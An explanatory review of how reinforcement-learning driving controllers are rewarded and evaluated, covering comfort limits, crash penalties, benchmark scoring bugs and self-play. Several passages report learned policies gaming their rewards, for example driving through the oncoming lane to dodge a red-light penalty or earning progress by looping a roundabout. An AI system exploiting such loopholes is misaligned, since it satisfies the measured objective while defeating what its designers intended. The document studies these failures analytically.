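| Delft simulator test, upper limit of "so-so" | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 | – | Ratings by 23 people |
| nuPlan | 2.40 | 4.05 | 4.89 | 4.13 along the car, 8.37 in total | Recorded expert driving |
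| ISO 22179 at 5 m/s | 4 | 5 | – | 5 as braking builds up | None given |
| ISO 22179 at 20 m/s | 2 | 3.5 | – | 2.5 as braking builds up | None given |
| UN Regulation 157, lane change | – | – | 1.0 beyond the bend | – | None given |

The Delft figures come from an experiment by de Winkel and colleagues. They put 23 university staff and students in half a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform and gave each 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways. The participants kept their eyes closed and rated each push against a reference set at 100. Afterwards they said which numbers matched words from "excellent" to "terrible". Forward pushes felt "excellent" up to 0.28 m/s² and "terrible" above 2.12 m/s².

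On the Delft scale, a car's acceleration can rate as terrible and still pass nuPlan's comfort check, which allows up to 2.40 m/s². The nuPlan limits describe how hard people drive, rather than what they find comfortable as passengers. The Delft thresholds may be too strict for ordinary travel, though, because participants said that not knowing when a push would come was itself uncomfortable. A passenger who can see a red light expects the car to brake.

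The UN's limit on sideways acceleration is close to the Delft one, and it requires slow manoeuvres. Moving 3.5 metres into the next lane while accelerating sideways at no more than 1 m/s² takes at least 3.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s covers 112 metres.

The evidence on jerk is weaker than the evidence on acceleration. De Winkel and colleagues expected higher jerk to feel worse, but 12 of their 23 participants rated it as less uncomfortable and only six as more. The likely reason is that pushes with higher jerk were shorter. A smooth push peaking at 1.1 m/s² lasted 0.86 seconds with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³, but 0.46 seconds with a peak jerk of 15 m/s³. Some participants said the shortest pushes were over too quickly to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick. The experiment therefore doesn't show that jerk is harmless, particularly as it included no abrupt steps in acceleration.

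On the same data, the ISO 2631 vibration method accounted for about 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, compared with 61% for the standard's shock model. The vibration method gives less weight to the slow movements that participants disliked most.

### A jump from braking to accelerating

If the I-24 controller's command jumped from full braking (−3 m/s²) to full acceleration (+1.5 m/s²) within 0.1 seconds, and the car followed it exactly, the jerk would be 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 m/s³. That is 11 times nuPlan's limit for jerk along the car, 15 times Hoberock's limit, and 50 times the 0.9 m/s³ that Naidja and colleagues use as their comfort limit. It is also three times the highest jerk in the Delft test. The ISO 22179 jerk limit would not apply, because it covers only the build-up of braking. The opposite jump, from +1.5 to −3 m/s², would produce 18 times the ISO limit at 20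 m/s.

These comparisons use raw jerk, whereas most published limits apply to smoothed data. Researchers usually calculate jerk from recorded speeds or accelerations, which magnifies any noise in the recording. Bae and colleagues could not measure jerk on the road because of this noise. The nuPlan software smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and then calculates jerk from a curve fitted over 1.5 seconds. With this method, a single jump of 4.5 m/s² in acceleration produces a peak jerk of about 4.5 m/s³, which is 9% over the limit, while the raw jerk is 11 times the limit.

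Smoothing can also hide a bad ride. If a car's acceleration alternated between −3 and +1.5 m/s² every 0.1 seconds, the car would shake five times a second. The fitted curve would show steady, gentle braking with almost no jerk, so the car would pass the comfort test.

### Why learned policies oscillate

Rapid switching of this kind is a known fault of learned controllers. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes trained policies that choose different actions at successive steps even though the situation has barely changed. In its highway example, a car switches needlessly between lane changes and speed changes.

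A learned policy can switch rapidly between actions for several reasons. It often has to choose between two actions of nearly equal value. If it estimates the future return at −5.00 for gentle braking and −5.01 for holding speed, a tiny error in an observation can reverse the choice. PPO and similar methods also sample actions randomly during training, and some methods add a bonus for staying random. If the randomness remains when the car drives, a policy that gives two actions equal probability will switch at half of its steps. The return doesn't discourage switching unless the reward function penalises it.

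The action oscillation ratio counts the switches:

ξ = average over drives of (number of steps at which the action differs from the previous one / number of steps)

A controller that changes its action at four of ten steps has a ratio of 0.4. Chen and colleagues designed the ratio for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. If a policy can output any number, almost every action differs slightly from the last, and the ratio is close to 1 even when the car drives smoothly.

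The ratio also ignores how large a change is and whether it was necessary. A step from −1.0 to −1.5 m/s² counts the same as one from −3 to +1.5 m/s². Its value depends on the time step too. In training, the I-24 controller held each acceleration for ten simulation steps, so counting every step would give it a ratio of at most about 0.1, however abruptly its acceleration changed.

Chen and colleagues reduce oscillation by mixing the policy with a rule that repeats the last action. If the rule has weight μ and the original policy would repeat the action with probability p, the chance of switching is (1 − μ)(1 − p). With p at 0.5 and μ at 0.6, mixing lowers that chance from 50% to 20%. A second learned function sets μ for each situation, so the car can still react quickly when necessary. In simulated highway driving and several Atari games, the method greatly reduced oscillation with almost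 no loss of performance. Chen and colleagues also prove that some mixture is at least as smooth and at least as good as the original policy, but a weight of zero already satisfies that, so the evidence of improvement comes from the experiments.

### Commands and realised motion

Smooth commands don't guarantee a smooth ride, because the same command has different effects at different speeds. If the front wheels of Xiaomi's simulated car turn from straight ahead to one degree within 0.1 seconds, the sideways jerk is 1.4 m/s³ at 5 m/s and 16 times as large, 23 m/s³, at 20 m/s.

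Rothenhäusler and colleagues calculate acceleration and jerk from the simulated car's motion, not from the commands it receives. For example, they multiply the car's speed by its yaw rate to get its sideways acceleration.

By this measure, policies without comfort limits exceeded even the aggressive profile on far more than a quarter of their driving steps, mostly because of sideways jerk. Their simulator let them switch from full braking to full throttle in one 0.1-second step. In a real car, the engine and brakes take time to respond, so the same command would produce less jerk.

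The action oscillation ratio can be misleading for the same reason. In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' designs, the command that each action number stands for depends on the car's state. A policy that keeps choosing the highest number has a ratio of zero while its acceleration increases step by step.

Realised motion also has a drawback, because it includes the effects of any software between the network and the wheels. Bench2Drive is a benchmark of 220 CARLA routes, each built around one difficult situation. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that its default controller sometimes replaces a network's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. When they disabled it on ten routes, the driving score of a network called UniAD fell from 53 to 20, while that of another network, VAD, stayed at 52. UniAD's good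 lane keeping in the standard test was therefore a poor measure of its own steering. For a fair test, researchers need to record both the commands, which show the network's output, and the motion, which shows what passengers would feel.

### Comfort without movement

Bench2Drive borrowed nuPlan's comfort check but applied it separately to each second of a drive. A stationary car satisfies every limit on acceleration and jerk, so when a car got stuck, each second it stood still counted as comfortable. Programming errors made this worse by causing moving cars to fail almost every time. The software assumed ten recordings a second when there were 20, which doubled the calculated jerk, and it compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large.

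Across eight driving systems, the resulting comfort score correlated strongly with time spent stationary (r = 0.97). UniAD and VAD had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores, and each was stationary more than 45% of the time. Correcting the errors reduced the correlation to 0.66, and it fell to 0.06 only when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort for each stretch of road instead of each second. Learned policies can oscillate, but CaRL, the only one of the eight trained by reinforcement learning, had the smoothest ride for its speed by the corrected measure, although its reward contained no comfort term.

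Comfort limits also count a necessary emergency stop as a failure. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves Bench2Drive's comfort score out of its main comparisons partly for this reason, because many of the benchmark's routes require hard braking or a sharp swerve. A better measure might exempt real emergencies, possibly using the UN regulation's definition of an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid.

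### Motion sickness and perceived danger

A car that gently speeds up and slows down for an hour may stay within every limit in the table and still make its passengers ill. The limits apply to individual jolts, but motion sickness can result from slow, repeated movements over a long period. The Delft test couldn't detect this either, because its pushes were short.

These limits also don't account for what passengers can see. A car following two metres behind a lorry at a constant 30 m/s has no acceleration or jerk, so its ride counts as perfectly comfortable. The same is true of a car that passes a parked van with 0.3 metres to spare. To detect this discomfort, researchers also need to measure distances and time gaps, or ask the passengers.

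## Why can a controller rewarded for progress accept crashes?

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each moment of driving, so designers have to combine collisions, comfort, progress and traffic rules in one formula. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues writes as

r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

The designers choose the weights. Most of the papers in the review add the terms without explicit weights, but the units then act as weights. Speed in km/h adds 3.6 times as much to the sum as the same speed in m/s.

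When the reward is a weighted sum, a gain on one term can make up for a loss on another. The weights therefore determine how many extra kilometres make up for a crash, whether or not the designers intended this.

### The price of a crash

Suppose a car has a 10 km trip to make. It earns 1 point per kilometre and loses C points if it crashes, which also ends the trip. Completing the trip scores 10, crashing halfway scores 5 − C, and staying parked scores 0. If C is 3, crashing halfway scores 2, which is more than staying parked scores.

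If C is more than 5, parking beats a certain crash, but driving may still be worth some risk of one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, measure how much. They look for the share of successful trips, p, at which driving and parking have the same average return:

p × 10 + (1 − p) × (5 − C) = 0

This gives p / (1 − p) = (C − 5) / 10, which is the number of completed trips for each crash. Each completed trip covers 10 km and the crash trip covers another 5, so

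km per crash = 10 × (C − 5) / 10 + 5 = C

The indifference point is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward. With a penalty of 100, it is one crash per 100 km, or 9.5 completed trips for each crash. A policy that crashes every 101 km therefore scores higher than a parked car. The distance per crash doesn't depend on trip length, because a car that earns 1 point per kilometre always needs C kilometres to offset a crash penalty of C.

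Other terms in the reward shift the indifference point. If comfort penalties average 0.3 per kilometre, the car gains only 0.7 per kilometre and must drive 143 km to offset a crash. A penalty for failing to arrive lowers the indifference point. If a parked car loses 20 points, it falls from 100 km per crash to 30. A designer who adds such a penalty to get the car moving also makes it accept more frequent crashes, even though the crash penalty hasn't changed.

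The exchange rate between progress and crashes also matters when the car cannot park. In ten minutes, a car covers 10 km at 60 km/h and 11 km at 66 km/h. With one point per kilometre and a crash penalty of 100, driving faster increases the expected reward until the added chance of a crash reaches slightly less than one percentage point.

Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, which most training programs use. Discounting can make the penalty for a crash count for less when the progress comes first. With the Xiaomi controller's discount factor, for example, a penalty of 100 for a crash 20 seconds away counts as 37 against progress made now.

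### What published rewards charged for a crash

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely. They had to write to the researchers for missing details, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive. In one of the ten, the simulated car could not crash, which left nine rewards to test.

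The table gives their estimated returns, without discounting.

| Driving task | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA's original reward | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| Town driving, after imitating humans | 36,000 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Town driving, with a motion planner | 549.6 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
| Town driving, from camera images | 1,200 | 599 | 25 |
| Roundabout | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 |
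| Motorway overtaking | 1,357.9 | 673.9 | 0 |
| Racing game | 1,065,960 | 532,980 | 0 |
| Crossing a junction | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through a crowd | −31.4 | −2,342 | −120 |

In the first seven rows, driving scores higher than staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash halfway. Knox and colleagues exempt one of these, the racing game, from real-world standards, but that still leaves six of the eight rows.

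The crash penalties were tiny compared with the rewards for moving. On the roundabout, a collision deducted 10 points, but the car could gain about 5 points every tenth of a second, so 0.2 seconds of driving could offset it. CARLA's original reward gave 1 point per metre and deducted 0.00002 for total collision damage. The reward for driving after imitation deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle and 1,000 for one second in the oncoming lane.

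The roundabout reward also shows why a policy might hit an obstacle instead of waiting behind it. A stationary car lost 1 point per second until the drive ended at 50 seconds. If something blocked the road for the whole drive, the car would lose 50 points by waiting and 10 by colliding.

Only the last two rewards rank parking above a certain crash, and their indifference points are one crash per 0.11 km at the junction and one per 1.02 km in the crowd. The crowd reward has a severe-looking penalty of 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5), with speed in m/s. At the average speed of 1.35 m/s, that is about 2,330 points. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash trip, which doesn't match this formula. The table uses −2,342, which does match and reproduces the published 1.02 km.)

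The crowd reward's indifference point depends heavily on the time limit. A parked car loses 1 point per second for 120 seconds. If the limit were 60 seconds, it would lose half as many points, and the indifference point would rise to 3.2 km per crash. Halving the limit therefore makes the reward three times as strict, though few designers would think of a time limit as a safety setting.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes by multiplying the police-reported crash rate for that age group by 37. This implies roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even under the strictest, the crowd reward, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable.

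The factor of 2,000 probably overstates the gap, because the crowd task involves driving at walking pace among pedestrians, and police never hear about many light contacts that a simulator would count. The result for the first seven rows doesn't depend on the human figures.

In every row, a completed trip scores higher than a crash, so even with a poor indifference point, training favours avoiding collisions when the policy can do so and keep moving. The low penalty for crashing matters when the policy can't do both, or when taking a risk gains progress.

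### Reward shaping and loopholes

Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that should lead to good results, on top of rewards for the results themselves. It is tempting in driving because the most important result, arriving safely, comes only at the end. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, including rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or leaving the lane centre.

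Shaping can discourage good driving in situations the designers did not consider. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In a milder case, acknowledged in one of the audited papers, a racing car kept to the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so didn't take the fastest line.

A loophole is a way to earn reward without doing what the designers wanted. If a car earns 1 point for every kilometre it drives in any direction, 100 laps of a 100-metre roundabout earn the same 10 points as a 10 km trip. Measuring progress along the route closes this loophole, because the car gains progress on one half of each lap and loses it on the other half.

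A designer can shape a reward without changing which policies are best by giving each state a value Φ, such as minus the remaining distance, and adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. When the discount factor γ is 1, these additions sum to zero around any loop. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with such a guarantee.

Progress along the route is an imperfect measure of what passengers want. Knox and colleagues compare a service that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same average progress, but most passengers would prefer the second.

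Designers usually choose reward weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This catches obvious loopholes, but it selects weights that produce acceptable driving in one simulator with one training method, and those weights may not reflect how heavily a crash should be penalized.

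Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, a crash that killed one person would cancel out the value of 11.6 million kilometres. Comfort and lawful driving would also need prices, which are harder to find.

### Why not use a much larger penalty?

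The main objection to a realistic crash penalty is that the car may learn not to move. Suppose a kilometre earns 1 point and a crash loses 75,000, in line with the sober teenager. An untrained policy that crashes once per kilometre loses about 75,000 points per kilometre, while a parked car loses nothing. Training will push the policy towards staying parked, and a parked car gets no driving experience to learn from.

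Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it gradually. A policy that crashes once per kilometre earns more reward by driving than by not driving only if the penalty is below 1. Once it crashes only every 10 km, the penalty can rise to nearly 10, and it can keep rising in this way to the intended value. They also point out that keeping the penalty small doesn't solve the problem, because it becomes too lenient as the policy improves.

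The reply is plausible, but Knox and colleagues did not test it, and they list a demonstration as future work. One difficulty is that a policy that crashes every 75,000 km provides very few crashes to learn from unless the simulator is extremely fast. Another option is to remove safety from the reward and treat it as a constraint, which avoids having to decide how heavily to penalize a crash relative to progress.

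### Penalising risk before a crash

A crash penalty applies only when the car crashes, so two drives without a collision score the same on safety, even if one car missed a cyclist by 10 centimetres. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues recommended combining a crash penalty with a continuous penalty for risk, such as a low time to collision. They also found that nine papers had no comfort term, and that none adapted the reward to the driving context.

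Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) built a reward along these lines in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. The car loses 25 to 50 points for a crash, depending on speed, and 50 for leaving the road. At each step, it gains up to 1 point for progress and can lose about as much for risk. Driving style has a quarter of the weight of progress, and comfort a sixteenth.

The risk penalty depends on the car's distance to other road users and the clearance it would need in a bad case. When the car is following another vehicle, the formula assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² while the controlled car accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s². If both are travelling at 4 m/s, the required clearance is 4.7 metres. The part of the penalty based on distance along the lane is 6% of its maximum at 4.7 metres, 78% at half that distance and 100% at contact, so the car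 is penalised for getting too close well before it hits anything.

Abouelazm and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the risk term in the reward. Both rewards included progress, traffic rules, driving style and comfort. They tested the policies in CARLA at three junctions that had no traffic lights and had not appeared in training.

| Traffic density | Collisions without → with risk term | Off-road without → with | Success without → with |
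|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The paper reports a 21% average reduction in collisions, which matches the average fall in percentage points; relative to the earlier rates, collisions fell by about 40%. But more cars left the road, which offset between 38% and 54% of that improvement. This is probably because the risk term penalises closeness to vehicles and obstacles at every step, whereas the penalty for leaving the road applies only once a car has left it. Knox and colleagues warn about this kind of side effect, and would probably class the risk term as reward shaping.

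Abouelazm and colleagues chose not to penalise cars for running out of time, so that a policy could wait at a junction. However, the driving-style term in their published formula still deducts 0.125 points for each step the car is stationary. After 200 steps, the deductions total 25 points, as much as the penalty for the mildest collision.

### Gigaflow and self-play

Gigaflow instead gives each simulated road user its own randomly chosen weights for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane, obeying lights and signs, and limiting acceleration and jerk (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). The policy receives its own weights as an input, but not those of other road users. Driving among copies of itself, it covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

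One network therefore learns to drive with many different penalties for crashing. Some of the simulated drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. The researchers can then choose the reward weights without retraining the network. For the 3-million-kilometre test, they chose settings that prioritised safety.

Gigaflow was also trained on far more driving than earlier policies. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Even at one crash per 75,000 km, that distance would include about 21,000 crashes to learn from.

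The policy needed much of this distance. Early in training, its cars left their lanes and crashed. It later learned to drive forward and avoid collisions, but in a test where several motorway lanes narrowed to one, its cars merged reliably only after about 90 million km. Crashes caused by a lack of skill can look like the result of a badly chosen penalty, and more training may reduce them without any change to the reward.

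On the nuPlan benchmark, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged nine unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise. They attributed four to pedestrians who walked into the car and two to other vehicles running red lights. These are the developers' own judgements, and all the tests were in simulation.

It is less clear how much of the result comes from self-play itself. *DriveZero* reports that letting Xiaomi's policy control up to ten other vehicles as well as the main car gave no consistent advantage over training a single car, even with twice as many training rounds. Gigaflow differed from that experiment in scale and in the variety of its simulated drivers.

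Self-play can also overemphasize progress. In *SPACER*, Chang and colleagues attribute the unnatural acceleration of self-play policies to rewarding cars only for reaching a goal and then removing them from the scene, which also thinned the traffic over time. After tying their policy to a model of human driving, they could drop the goal reward without losing performance.

### The Tartu policies

Sisask and colleagues, who published the Tartu policies in August 2026, tried to build on Gigaflow's ideas with networks about a tenth the size. They hope eventually to use such a policy on a real car in the city. Their paper gives the formula and the range of weights for each reward term, so readers can work out how much reward a policy loses by crashing.

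A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. With a limit of 50 km/h, that comes to 3.6 points per kilometre. A collision subtracts C × (1 + 0.1 × speed) points, with speed in m/s and C drawn between 0 and 1. Even at C = 1, the strictest setting and the one the researchers used for testing, a car that crashes at 50 km/h loses only 2.4 points. Ignoring the smaller terms in the reward, it earns those points back in about 0.7 km of driving.

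The better of the two policies drove much more safely than that. On three sets of CARLA routes, it hit another vehicle once every 10 to 50 km. In training, a collision also ended the drive for any car whose C was at least 0.5, so that car lost its later waypoints too. A car can usually avoid a collision with little loss of progress. An indifference point therefore shows how bad the driving could become before the reward favoured parking, but it is a poor forecast of how often a policy will crash.

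Raising the penalty for hitting the edge of the road also had limited effects. This penalty had its own random weight between 0 and 1. Cars with very low weights left the road more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no visible difference. The remaining departures probably had more to do with the controller's limited driving skill than with the size of the penalty.

Other failures came from what the reward measured. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane and penalised cars for crossing it. The policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane and entered the junction without a penalty. This detour accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. A larger penalty for crossing the line would make the detour more attractive. Sisask and colleagues propose penalising any car that drives through the junction on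 red. They could not explain why Gigaflow, with what they believe was a very similar reward, rarely ran red lights.

The reward had no penalty for stop-sign violations, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs and the researchers did not want the car to stop at every yield sign. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had no need to interact with other traffic. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The collision penalty had taught the policy to stop when it expected a conflict, but the law requires a stop at every stop sign.

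The policy also relied on other cars to give way. In training, the other moving cars were copies of the policy that had also learned to avoid collisions, which helps explain why cars on the main road so often yielded to cars from side roads. CARLA's cars don't cooperate in the same way. When the policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both braked and then neither moved. They didn't collide, so the crash penalty did not discourage the manoeuvre.

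Some of these faults are hard to fix with another reward term. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general formula for whether a car yielded properly, and they suggest learning such behaviour from people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* by adding a small amount of human driving data to self-play.

Another approach, used in *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is to make the simulated traffic more varied by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards and ways of moving. The resulting policies scored 0.631 on a Waymo test of realism, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow and 0.604 for a version in which all road users shared the same rewards and movement. The cars keep Gigaflow's reward formula with one main change, which is that hitting a pedestrian carries twice the penalty of hitting another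 road user at the same speed.

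## Does smoother driving make collisions harder to avoid?

Given enough warning, a car can stop both safely and smoothly. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s comes up behind a stationary queue. If it starts braking 100 metres away, it must decelerate at 2 m/s² to stop in time. Starting at 40 metres raises that to 5 m/s², above the 4.05 m/s² limit in nuPlan's comfort check.

Suppose the software limits braking to 4 m/s². If the car starts braking 40 metres from the queue, it hits the queue at 8.9 m/s. Adding a jerk limit of 4 m/s³ raises the impact speed to 12.6 m/s, because braking then takes one second to reach 4 m/s². Without either limit, a car on a dry road could brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 25 metres.

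Limits on steering have a similar effect. At 20 m/s, a car that accelerates sideways at 8 m/s² needs 14 metres of road to move over by 2 metres, ignoring the distance it needs to straighten up. At 1 m/s², it needs 40 metres. Hard steering is especially useful at high speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes combinations of closing speed and distance at which braking can no longer prevent an impact but rapid steering still can.

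Comfort limits therefore reduce safety only slightly when nothing unexpected happens during a drive. Their effect on collisions depends on how often a controller gets into situations that need more force than the limits allow.

### Building comfort limits into the controls

Rothenhäusler and colleagues measured that effect in PufferDrive, a fast simulator that represents traffic as moving rectangles seen from above. They trained policies on 80,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on 10,000 others. Each policy drove every vehicle in a scene. Each training run used PPO for 2 billion steps, with a simple reward based on collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. They trained each design three times with different random seeds.

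The designs differed in how they turned the network's choice into motion:

- **Classic** offers a fixed list of 7 accelerations and 13 steering rates, with no comfort limits.
- **Classic (steer angle)** sets the angle of the front wheels directly, also without comfort limits.
- **Jerk** lets the network choose jerk, which the simulator adds up into acceleration. It caps acceleration, but some of the available jerks exceed the comfort limits.
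- **Bounded jerk** offers only jerks within the limits.
- **Clipped** starts from Classic's list and replaces any forbidden command with the nearest allowed one.
- **Adaptive** spreads the same number of options over the allowed range at every step.

The last three designs enforced either the aggressive comfort profile or the stricter normal one.

Clipping causes trouble because the allowed steering range shrinks quickly with speed. With the wheels nearly straight, the fastest allowed steering rate is approximately

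sideways jerk limit × distance between axles / speed²

Under a jerk limit of 4 m/s³, a car with 3 metres between its axles can turn its front wheels at up to 27.5 degrees a second when travelling at 5 m/s, but at only 1.7 degrees a second at 20 m/s.

Suppose the fixed list contains 13 steering rates from −30 to 30 degrees a second, in steps of 5. At 5 m/s, clipping changes only the two extreme rates. At 20 m/s, it turns every rate except zero into −1.7 or 1.7 degrees a second, so the network can only keep the steering angle fixed or change it as fast as the limits allow. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this "grid collapse".

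The adaptive design avoids it by repeating four calculations every 0.1 seconds.

1. Find the accelerations that the limits allow at the next step. With a jerk limit of 4 m/s³, for example, a car braking at 1 m/s² could change to anything between 0.6 and 1.4 m/s² of braking.
2. Test 17 steering rates around the current one. For each, find the accelerations that also keep the sideways motion within limits. The two commands interact because sideways acceleration depends on speed as well as steering.
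3. Choose the largest rectangle of allowed combinations, so that any acceleration inside it is compatible with any steering rate inside it.
4. Spread the 7 × 13 options over that rectangle. The middle option repeats the previous command if the limits still allow it.

In the example at 20 m/s, the network would again have 13 distinct steering rates, about 0.3 degrees a second apart. However, the same option produces different commands at different moments, so the network also receives the rectangle's edges and the previous command as inputs. The clipped design receives them too, which makes the comparison fairer.

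### What the limits cost

The table gives percentages of cars. The last column contains cars that neither crashed, left the road nor arrived, calculated from the other three.

| Design | Limits enforced | Reached goal | Collided | Left road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | None | 98.74 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Classic (steer angle) | None | 98.79 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Jerk | Acceleration only | 97.68 | 1.16 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
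| Bounded jerk | Aggressive | 96.39 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Clipped | Aggressive | 96.77 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Adaptive | Aggressive | 96.89 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Bounded jerk | Normal | 92.32 | 2.39 | 1.27 | 4.02 |
| Clipped | Normal | 92.51 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 4.15 |
| Adaptive | Normal | 92.73 | 2.27 | 1.15 | 3.85 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that enforcing the limits "costs little", since the aggressive profile reduced the share of cars reaching their goals by less than two percentage points. They also argue that the unlimited policies are an unfair standard for comparison. Those policies often exceeded the aggressive profile's limits, and their worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. A low collision rate that depends on such manoeuvres reflects what the simulator allows more than how well the policy drives.

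Sisask and colleagues found separate evidence that PufferDrive is too permissive. In their early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible on a real road. The researchers had to add a friction limit that makes a car run wide if it enters a bend too fast.

But collisions more than tripled under the aggressive profile. This increase is hard to see in the goal completion rate because nearly every car reached its goal in both cases. The rate fell by 1.85 percentage points, with collisions accounting for 1.17 and road departures for 0.46. The normal profile raised collisions to 2.27%, nearly five times the original rate. More than half of the drop in goal completion under this profile came from cars that were still driving when time ran out, probably because they accelerated more gently.

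It is hard to tell how much of the increase in collisions comes from losing emergency manoeuvres. The jerk design had a collision rate of 1.16% even though it allowed jerks beyond the aggressive limits. It capped acceleration, and it was harder to learn because a single choice of jerk barely changes the car's path. Restricting the available jerks raised the rate to 1.79%. Both versions command jerk, so this comparison is better evidence that jerk limits make collisions harder to avoid.

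The policies may also have learned too little caution. A car that cannot brake suddenly should leave a longer gap, but the reward had no term for following distance. More training or a penalty for short time gaps might recover some of the lost safety, but the experiment tested neither. The limits also applied to every car in the scene, whereas on a real road a nearby human driver could still brake hard to avoid a car with these limits.

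Enforcing the aggressive profile didn't make the ride gentle either. The adaptive policy accelerated or braked harder than the normal profile allows in about 74% of its driving steps. The reward didn't include comfort, so training didn't encourage the policy to use less force than the limits permitted.

The paper reports comfort violations below 1% for the adaptive design in its abstract and below 0.01% in its conclusion. Both figures can be true, but the second is a hundred times as strict. The remaining violations occurred when the physical limit on steering angle prevented the software from enforcing the comfort limits.

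The adaptive method's advantage over clipping was also small. Under the aggressive profile, their collision rates differed by 0.03 percentage points, about the size of the variation between seeds. Under the normal profile, clipping had fewer collisions, while the adaptive method kept more cars on the road and got more of them to their goals. Grid collapse may matter more at motorway speeds or in tight manoeuvres. In a hand-built slalom, the adaptive policy reached all its goals, but the bounded-jerk policy did not.

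### Training for emergencies

A controller trained only for emergencies can ignore comfort. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained such a controller by racing it in simulation among 15 other cars. One version drove in the same direction as the other cars, and a second drove in the opposite direction.

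The car earned up to 5 points per step for using the throttle. There was no crash penalty, but a crash ended the run, so the car lost all later rewards, worth at most 500 points with a discount factor of 0.99. Stopping permanently would lose the same rewards. This reward design may be acceptable for a system that takes over when a crash is imminent, but it would be poor for everyday driving.

The researchers transferred both policies to a one-tenth-scale car without further training. At a model junction, another car approached from the right, head-on or from the left. The researchers ran ten trials for each direction of approach at 1 m/s and compared the policies with a conventional controller that plans ahead.

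| Controller | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Raced with the traffic | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Raced against the traffic | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The head-on result is the most informative, because in each of the other directions both race-trained policies beat the conventional controller by only one trial, which could easily be chance. Even the better policy crashed in 9 of its 30 trials.

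Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the conventional controller's poor head-on result to slow computation. The controller took 13.2 milliseconds to choose a command, while the network took 0.2 milliseconds. But at 1 m/s, the car moves only 1.3 centimetres in 13.2 milliseconds, so the controller's simplified model of the vehicle may have mattered more.

The test is also weak evidence about driving at the limit of grip. At 1 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² stops in about 6 centimetres. A full-size car avoiding a crash at 20 m/s is subject to much larger forces, and so are its passengers.

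Even this policy needed some smoothing. The simulator allowed the steering to jump from one extreme to the other in a single step, which made the real car weave. The researchers added a 2-point penalty for that reversal, which discouraged the most extreme oscillation but still allowed a single sharp turn.

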